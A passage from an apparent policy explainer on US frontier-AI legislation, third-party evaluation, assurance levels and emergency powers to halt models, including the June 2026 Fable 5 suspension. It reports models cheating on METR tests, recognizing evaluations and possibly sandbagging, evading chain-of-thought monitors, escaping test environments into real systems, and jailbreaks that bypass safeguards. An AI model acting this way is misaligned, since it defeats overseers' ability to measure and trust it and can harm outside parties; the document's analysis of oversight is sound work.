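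METR has relied on donations and has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their operators, has combined grants with paid work for developers. An evaluator funded by donations does not have to fear losing a developer's fee, but donors can also withdraw their support. If Congress made evaluations compulsory, developers would need far more testing than philanthropy now funds.

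Evaluators funded by donations still depend on developers for access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 model in August 2025, OpenAI shared confidential technical information on the condition that its legal and communications staff approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but they can't know what METR would have written without it.

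NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act's right of access would help IVOs and auditors, but would do less for a group like METR if it chose not to become a licensed verifier.

Some groups depend less on developers' cooperation. A member of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, writes in a comment on the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A group in that position can criticize Halyard freely, but it may have to rely on what Halyard publishes.

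Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If engineers think a candid conversation could get them fired, an evaluator may never learn which records to request, even with full legal access.

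### Reputation, licensing and liability

Supporters of private verifiers reply that a lenient verifier has a lot to lose. Fathom wants competing verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes" and wants the government to revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. Fathom campaigns for this model, but it doesn't accept donations from corporations, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial reason to favor weak verification.

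Losing its reputation can destroy an auditor. Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when Enron collapsed, and was effectively out of business within a year. But that risk had not been enough to make Andersen challenge Enron, perhaps because the partners who handled the account benefited immediately, while the whole firm shared the risk. The rating agencies had even older reputations, and the three largest still dominate their market, partly because companies that issue bonds have few alternatives.

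Verifiers might be similarly hard to replace. If only two had licenses and the Under Secretary revoked one, the other would have to take on every very large developer at once. To keep the system working, the Under Secretary might settle for a warning. The threat of revocation would be more credible if there were several verifiers with spare capacity, but it is difficult to sustain that many with so few customers.

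Licensing also works only if leniency is detected, as the Gujarat auditors' experience shows. In the earlier example, if rechecks always caught leniency and led to revocation, rechecking a random fifth of reports would deter a verifier with four clients but not one whose only client was Halyard. The Under Secretary could recheck that verifier more often, or refuse to license organizations that get most of their income from one developer.

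The risk of being sued by disaster victims for carelessness could help keep verifiers independent, but the FRONTIER Act's immunity removes most of that risk. Congress could instead let victims sue for gross negligence and cap the damages at several times the verifier's annual fees. The cap would keep one disaster from bankrupting every organization in the field, but it would leave most of the victims' losses uncovered.

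Congress could also keep private verifiers but stop developers from choosing them. The Under Secretary could collect fees from the developers, assign each developer a verifier for a fixed term, and have another verifier repeat a random share of the work. With three licensed verifiers, Halyard would then have only a one-in-three chance of getting the most optimistic one. Developers could reasonably object that each new verifier would learn their secrets and need months to understand their systems. Terms of two or three years would limit both problems but give a verifier more time to become friendly with the company it examines.

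## Whether today's tests can support a safety verdict

Even a perfectly independent verifier needs tests that work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits exceed its catastrophic risk. For Halyard's H-4, that means estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A rough estimate for nerve agents alone multiplies three quantities:

*p* ≈ *n* × *f* × *u*

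Here *n* is the number of people each year who seriously try to make a nerve agent with H-4, *f* is the chance that any given one of them gets past the safeguards, and *u* is the chance that H-4's help then leads to a mass attack. If *n* is 20, *f* is 5% and *u* is one in 1,000, then *p* is one in 1,000, as in the earlier example.

But suppose the verifier can say only that *f* is between 1% and 50%, and *u* between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Then *p* could be anywhere from one in 50,000 to one in 10. For a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss ranges from $1 million to $5 billion a year. If H-4 produces $2 billion of benefits a year, it passes easily at the low end of that range and fails badly at the high end.

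Testing H-4 without its safeguards helps estimate *u*, and attacking the safeguards helps estimate *f*. No test of the model can measure *n*, because it depends on what criminals and terrorists intend. CDT points out that people's misuse of AI systems is hard to predict and that experts have reached little agreement on the key risks.

Benefits are uncertain too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favor tidy tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work. If he is right, a verifier who relied on test scores could overestimate both H-4's benefits and its dangers.

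### Finding a capability and ruling one out

It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. When H-4 solves 62 nerve agent problems, a chemist can check the answers. If it had solved none, it might lack the knowledge, but the testers might also have phrased the problems badly or failed to give it useful tools. Or H-4 might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

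Ruling out a danger used to be easier because models failed at simple things. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that weak was unlikely to help anybody design a weapon. By 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that the highest score a model can legitimately reach is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model that scores near that maximum could have almost any more advanced ability, so its score can't rule out a danger.

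Evaluators can write harder tests, but these cost more. To measure how hard a task is, they usually pay people to attempt it. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, getting two specialists to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That sum excludes the cost of writing the tasks and is about a fifteenth of CAISI's annual budget.

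Developers sometimes deal with this uncertainty by assuming that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, a level that calls for extra safeguards under OpenAI's own framework. This approach is sensible, but it makes safety depend on those safeguards, which OpenAI believes "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

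### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family. The model often cheated, exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The measured result depended mostly on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

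| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may understate the danger, because a model that finds a flaw in a test has shown a skill that hackers use. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

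METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That evidence is a reasonable basis for a forecast but a weak one for a safety certificate, because the developer supplied the scores and an unusually dangerous model might depart from the trend.

Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed.

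A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard for some dangers. A hacker can often try again after a failure, so a model that succeeds one time in ten may be useful enough. But an amateur chemist may not survive a serious mistake, so reliability matters more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

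In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some evidence that models still lack the judgment that research requires, and it suggests that evaluators can't yet rely on AI to invent the tests they are missing.

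### Models that recognize tests

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could cause a similar problem without anyone planning it if it learned during training to tell tests from real use and behaved differently in each.

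According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". That comparison gives no rate, but two figures from 2025 suggest the scale of the problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

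Both figures are for models that are now old. The 13% also includes only cases where the model said it suspected a test, and thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra often recognized tests without saying so.

Conflicting test results are hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. A second outside evaluator, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. thezvi suspects that the newer model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The evaluators may instead have tested different skills. A verifier would have to decide which explanation was right before judging the model.

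Evaluators have some ways to look for misbehavior that ordinary tests could miss. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internal workings to repeat that experiment. METR has also used one model to watch another for signs that the second is secretly working on an additional task. The accuracy of this method depended on the relative strength of the two models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

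Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehavior partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR believes evaluators can't determine which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

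### Whether safeguards hold

Testers can't try every way to break H-4's chemical weapons filter. Suppose they make 3,000 attempts and all of them fail. They can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. If malicious users make 50,000 attempts in a year, up to 50 could still get through.

The real number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that attackers use the same mix of methods as the testers. Attackers look for methods the testers missed, and once one attacker finds a reliable method, others can copy it. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been through safety evaluations when another company found a way around its safeguards.

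It may be more useful to measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took its experts ten minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A verifier could report such a figure for H-4 and compare it with a rival's. It would still have to judge whether seven hours was enough to stop a determined attacker, who may have months.

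Safeguards can also weaken between versions. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion resisted jailbreaks less well, so it changed how they refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI caught the problem in testing, but the weaker resistance is another reason not to assume that a favorable finding about one version applies to the next.

### Evaluations that caused harm

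A realistic hacking test gives a model tools, targets and often fewer restrictions than it has when customers use it. If the test environment has a gap, the model may reach a real target. This happened in OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026 that models under test had entered real companies' systems.

These incidents are strong evidence of capability because the companies had real defenses, not ones testers built. But outsiders who never agreed to take part had to deal with the consequences.

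Tighter containment may make a test less informative. A model on a completely isolated computer can't attack a hospital, but the missing internet connection may help it detect that it is being tested. An evaluator could build a convincing imitation of the internet, at considerable expense, or give the model limited, closely monitored access to the real one. An IVO testing H-4 on its own computers would face the same choice, so the Under Secretary would have reason to examine an applicant's containment as carefully as its tests.

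### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to describe how strong a conclusion an outside examination can support. Its "audit" is broader than the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. Under the paper's definition, auditors use deep and secure access to confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

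They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says. The highest level is meant to catch deliberate deception, and they compare it to verifying an arms control treaty. The dates and costs below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; limited company documents | Intentional concealment, undisclosed models, capabilities that take sophisticated methods to reveal | Now |
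| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, problems in areas not sampled | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
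| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several work for groups that conduct or promote outside assessments, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow. Even so, they report that as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and the best assessments had only just reached the first level. Most assessments were also done only once and focused on models, with little attention to how companies made decisions.

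An auditor who judges one model correctly can still misjudge the company. Suppose the public version of H-4 passes every test. Halyard might have given a large customer a version with fewer restrictions, or might connect the public version to new tools a week later. A thief who copied the weights could run H-4 without the filter. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and withdraw a finding when the conditions it depended on changed.

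The FRONTIER Act's right of access could help an IVO reach the second level. The third would be harder, partly because someone other than the company being examined must pay the auditor. An IVO that Halyard hired and paid directly would fail that condition however much access it had.

### What deeper access has achieved

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than the public had, including access to the model's raw chain of thought. However, as with GPT-5, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

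METR got more access to Anthropic later that year. From August 12 to October 29, it examined data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The access resembled the second assurance level, but METR was investigating only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. An evaluator without access to the company's data would have had little evidence beyond those answers.

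Even with that access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of what METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to rely more on METR's judgment. A regulator with a right to the unredacted report would be better able to check METR's conclusions.

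If METR's central estimate is correct, verdicts will also go out of date sooner. An IVO could wait up to six months between assessments, and at the new pace that would allow as much progress as a year at the old one.

### Whether a mandate would produce the missing methods

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a related objection to OpenAI's June blueprint. She argues that the duties it lists must be carried out in sequence, and that some depend on work nobody has done. Companies can't hire certified assessors until CAISI has certified some, and CAISI can't certify them without standards. Those standards depend on agreed ways to measure dangers. No such methods exist for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan thinks even chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities lack agreed tests.

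Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the missing measurements with the companies. Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a public law could enforce industry's preferences. She would let companies contribute expertise, but CAISI would make the final decisions, publish the methods and have independent researchers validate them.

OpenAI would also let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

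Supporters of a mandate can reply that the methods are missing partly because few organizations have to pay for them. A legal requirement would give evaluators customers and researchers a reason to work on the problem. OpenAI's blueprint reflects some of this thinking. It would first give CAISI money, staff, secure computers and the power to make grants to new assessment groups. It would require evaluations only once CAISI had enough expertise. Brundage and colleagues also make their dates for the higher assurance levels depend on investment.

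Congress has a precedent for setting a requirement before the technology to meet it exists. In 1970 it ordered carmakers to cut two major pollutants by 90% within about five years, when nobody had a practical device for doing so. The companies won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

The comparison with exhaust rules is only partly reassuring, because regulators already knew how to measure exhaust and could test whether any new device worked. No equivalent measurement exists for frontier models. A mandate could pay for more testers, secure facilities and human attempts at long tasks, but it is less likely to produce a way to prove that a model isn't hiding an ability in time for a deadline. If the law required a verdict anyway, verifiers might settle for tests that were easy to complete.

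Congress could start with the parts that work by requiring access, testing and detailed reports immediately, and postpone any formal finding that a model is safe until evaluators had shown that their methods could detect known problems. Developers could help by secretly training a few models to hide a dangerous ability, so that regulators could see which evaluators found it. Regulators would have good reason not to rely on the verdict of an evaluator that missed it, though even one that found it might miss other kinds of deception.

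### What a verdict on H-4 could say

A careful verifier could already confirm from logs and interviews that Halyard's engineers had followed the company's framework, repeat some of the company's tests, and report that H-4 had solved 62 nerve agent problems with the filter off. It could also state how long a named team had spent attacking the filter and whether the team had succeeded.

The verifier could also check Halyard's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR could identify these weaknesses without proving that the model was dangerous.

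Nobody could honestly certify that H-4 has no undiscovered dangerous ability, that the filter will withstand every future attack, or that H-4 will behave in use as it did in tests. A verifier can still give an opinion on whether H-4's benefits exceed its catastrophic risk, but it will depend heavily on assumptions about *n*, *f* and *u*. Publishing those assumptions as ranges would let the Under Secretary see how easily the verdict could change.

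Evidence for an adverse finding can be much firmer. If a tester uses an ordinary account to get working nerve agent instructions past H-4's filter, a cleared chemist can confirm that they are correct. The verifier can then show that the safeguard failed without estimating how many terrorists will try the same method.

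## Who may halt a model, and on what grounds

Halyard can keep H-4 on the market even after the model's filter is proven to have failed, unless someone with legal power over the company acts on the finding.

The mildest response is to publish the finding and hope that customers object, though most would have little reason to leave over a leak that doesn't affect them. Fines and court orders are stronger, but under the FRONTIER Act they enforce duties such as hiring an IVO, so they might not make Halyard fix a weak filter. The strongest response is to suspend the model, and the proposals in Congress differ sharply over who may do that.

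### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to Petrel, which has no IVO, as well as to Halyard. The bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Because a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable chance of disaster, a Secretary could argue that the risk is "present" as soon as a dangerous model exists. A court would probably expect more urgency, because otherwise "imminent" would add nothing.

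The Secretary could issue a narrow order that bars H-4 from answering chemistry questions, cuts off certain users, or allows access only with a particular safeguard switched on. Unless it said otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of H-4 and later models trained largely on H-4's outputs. It would bind Halyard and anyone who knowingly worked with Halyard to evade it, but not an unrelated party who already had a copy of the weights.

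Suppose Halyard's IVO determines on March 1 that H-4 poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, events could run as follows:

1. By March 4 the IVO refers the matter to the Secretary, because it has 72 hours to do so.
2. On March 5 the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Halyard must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
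3. By March 15 Halyard may apply for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
4. By April 14, if Halyard applied on the last possible day, the Secretary decides the case.
5. On April 19, after 45 days, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
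6. A final order issued on April 15 lasts 90 days, until July 14. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a fresh finding based on the facts at that point.

The Secretary could also act without a referral, for example after reading an incident report. The Under Secretary for AI Security would advise the Secretary, who could ignore the advice. The hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, so Halyard would be asking the official who signed the order to agree that it was a mistake. Halyard could separately apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

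Halyard could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the appeals court there. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that gives officials a lot of discretion.

No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore halt H-4 for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it to a judge, though not twice on the same facts. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

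A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation, about 60% of Halyard's average daily revenue. Anyone who willfully broke an order could spend up to ten years in prison, which might worry executives more than a fine their company would pay.

### Anthropic's court-order mechanism

Under the draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices, Commerce could halt a model only by asking a judge of the same Washington district court, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell Commerce about an imminent danger.

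The draft uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and damage but has a shorter list of dangers. According to Politico, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, so under the shorter list a judge could not halt H-4 for helping someone make one.

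Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, says that Commerce would also have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would not defer to the department's judgment. The court would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the company wants courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and that the draft's standard should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

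American safety law requires a court order for some emergency shutdowns but not others. When a workplace is imminently dangerous, the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge to intervene. The judge can act before hearing from the employer, but such an order lasts no more than five days. In a mine, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger orders the miners out immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterward. thezvi wants AI models to be taken down first and the arguments heard afterward, because some AI disasters might be impossible to undo.

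Courts may have to decide whether to halt a model even without a new law. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order barring further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, thezvi reports.

### Kill-switch bills

A company can carry out an order to halt a model only if it has the technical means. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require operators of the largest commercial systems to maintain those means. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out any order itself, with no single government button. Each would need to be able to block new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable one capability or shut the model down.

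The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the orders and would have to match them to the danger. Grounds for an order would include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or changing its own safety restrictions. A model's unintended conduct would also be grounds if it caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Those figures are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but they refer to harm that has already happened. The maximum fine for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

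The sponsors introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill does not cover incidents during structured testing or models that outsiders can't use. The break-in involved both. It had also ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so an emergency order could not have stopped it. An order could still have kept OpenAI from running similar tests until it had fixed the containment.

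This timing supports the view of Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a bill to stop an intrusion immediately. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the federal requirement and do no more. That objection applies to almost any minimum standard, and such a bill would still require a company without a reliable off switch to build one.

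Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a broader bill, according to Crowell & Moring. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place, without requiring officials to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. It would also punish company employees who disabled technical safeguards.

### The June 2026 suspension

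The government has already forced a frontier model off the market without any of these laws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to far fewer customers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both models, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

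The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, cites public reports about the company that alerted officials. The company reportedly feared that the bypass gave users Fable 5's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

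Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet the directive restricted every foreign national. Mayer Brown says the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn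 the directive.

Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to DW, his letter to the company cited its agreement to look for security problems and address them. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. There is no indication in these accounts of which test Fable 5 had failed in early June or passed by the end of the month.

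### The same episode under each proposal

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have needed to make a preliminary determination that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A few minor, known flaws would hardly have supported that determination, but it would have been easier to defend if the bypass let users find and exploit unknown flaws. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which spread partly through a Windows flaw, did about $10 billion in damage.

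Anthropic would have received a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, normally, a chance to fix the problem first. The order could have restricted only Fable 5's use for hacking tasks. But the model might not have returned any sooner. A provisional order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, so the whole 19-day suspension would have fallen within the period when courts could hear only constitutional claims.

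The Act would also forbid all federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could perhaps have avoided this rule by citing foreign intelligence services instead, as he did in June. Anthropic would then have had to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of his real reason.

Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would have stayed available until a judge ruled against it. If the evidence was as thin as Anthropic claimed, the judge would probably have refused to do so. But the draft might not have prevented the June directive. It bars other agencies from suspending models, but Commerce administers export controls, and Cimino says the draft leaves them in place.

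The Kill Switch Act would almost certainly not have applied. A model released that week could not have earned $500 million the year before, and the bill's triggers mostly concern models that misbehave, not users who get around safeguards. Yet the sponsors cited the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they announced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. S. 2938 would not have blocked Fable 5 either, as long as Anthropic cooperated with testing. Without bill text, it is unclear whether the SAFE AI outline's emergency power would have applied.

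### Dangers that are serious but not imminent

H-4 shows why Fathom wants the government to have more power before a catastrophe is imminent. H-4 produces $2 billion in benefits and $50 million in expected losses a year. No sensible Secretary would suspend it for 45 days, because that would cost the public about $250 million in benefits and prevent only about $6 million in expected losses.

A cheap safeguard would be a much better response, but the bill gives the Secretary no clear power to order one unless the danger is imminent. Developers would probably challenge in court any regulation intended to create that power.

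When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive that requires owners to inspect or repair the aircraft by a deadline, often while they keep flying it. A similar order could give Halyard 30 days to add the monitor its IVO recommended, with fines if it missed the deadline. Officials could intervene more often and on weaker evidence, but a mistaken order to add a monitor would do much less harm than a mistaken suspension.

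### A political appointee's power to halt a model

The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, and a president may dislike a particular company. CNA reports that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export control directive. The ban doesn't show that the directive was retaliation, but it helps explain why the company would rather face a judge.

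Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials less power to write rules and to shut models down. He thinks new bills should go further than the Act now that political support for safety has grown. But he concedes that limiting these two powers might make sense to someone who distrusts the executive branch, because they are the ones a hostile president could most easily abuse.

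Anthropic has taken the same position on a Senate bill, objecting to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, according to Punchbowl's unnamed sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The disagreement reportedly helped put the bill on hold. thezvi takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic is putting its business interests first.

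A Commerce Secretary might be able to coerce a company without issuing a suspension order. Halyard would lose about $740 million in revenue during a 45-day suspension, so a private warning that one was coming might be enough to make it give in to an unrelated demand. The warning would not require the Secretary to write a finding or send anything to Congress. If only a judge could halt a model, the threat would be weaker, but Commerce would lose time in a real emergency.

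Congress could reduce both problems by borrowing from the workplace rule. The Secretary could halt a model immediately, but the order would expire after five days unless a judge extended it. The judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly, perhaps with help from CAISI. Under this approach, a court would have heard the case for suspending Fable 5 by June 17, two weeks before the model came back.

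## Whether federal rules should replace state laws

Most of the powers described above to halt a model would need a new act of Congress. Frontier developers' existing binding safety duties come mainly from state law. A federal law could replace those duties, leave them alone or keep only the stricter ones. According to Saxena, the June draft's provision on this issue drew the most opposition.

### What the three states require

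California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Every developer of such a model has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Petrel, which has almost no revenue, would have only the first two duties. Halyard would have all of them, and so would Tamarack if its revenue last year was $550 million.

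The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

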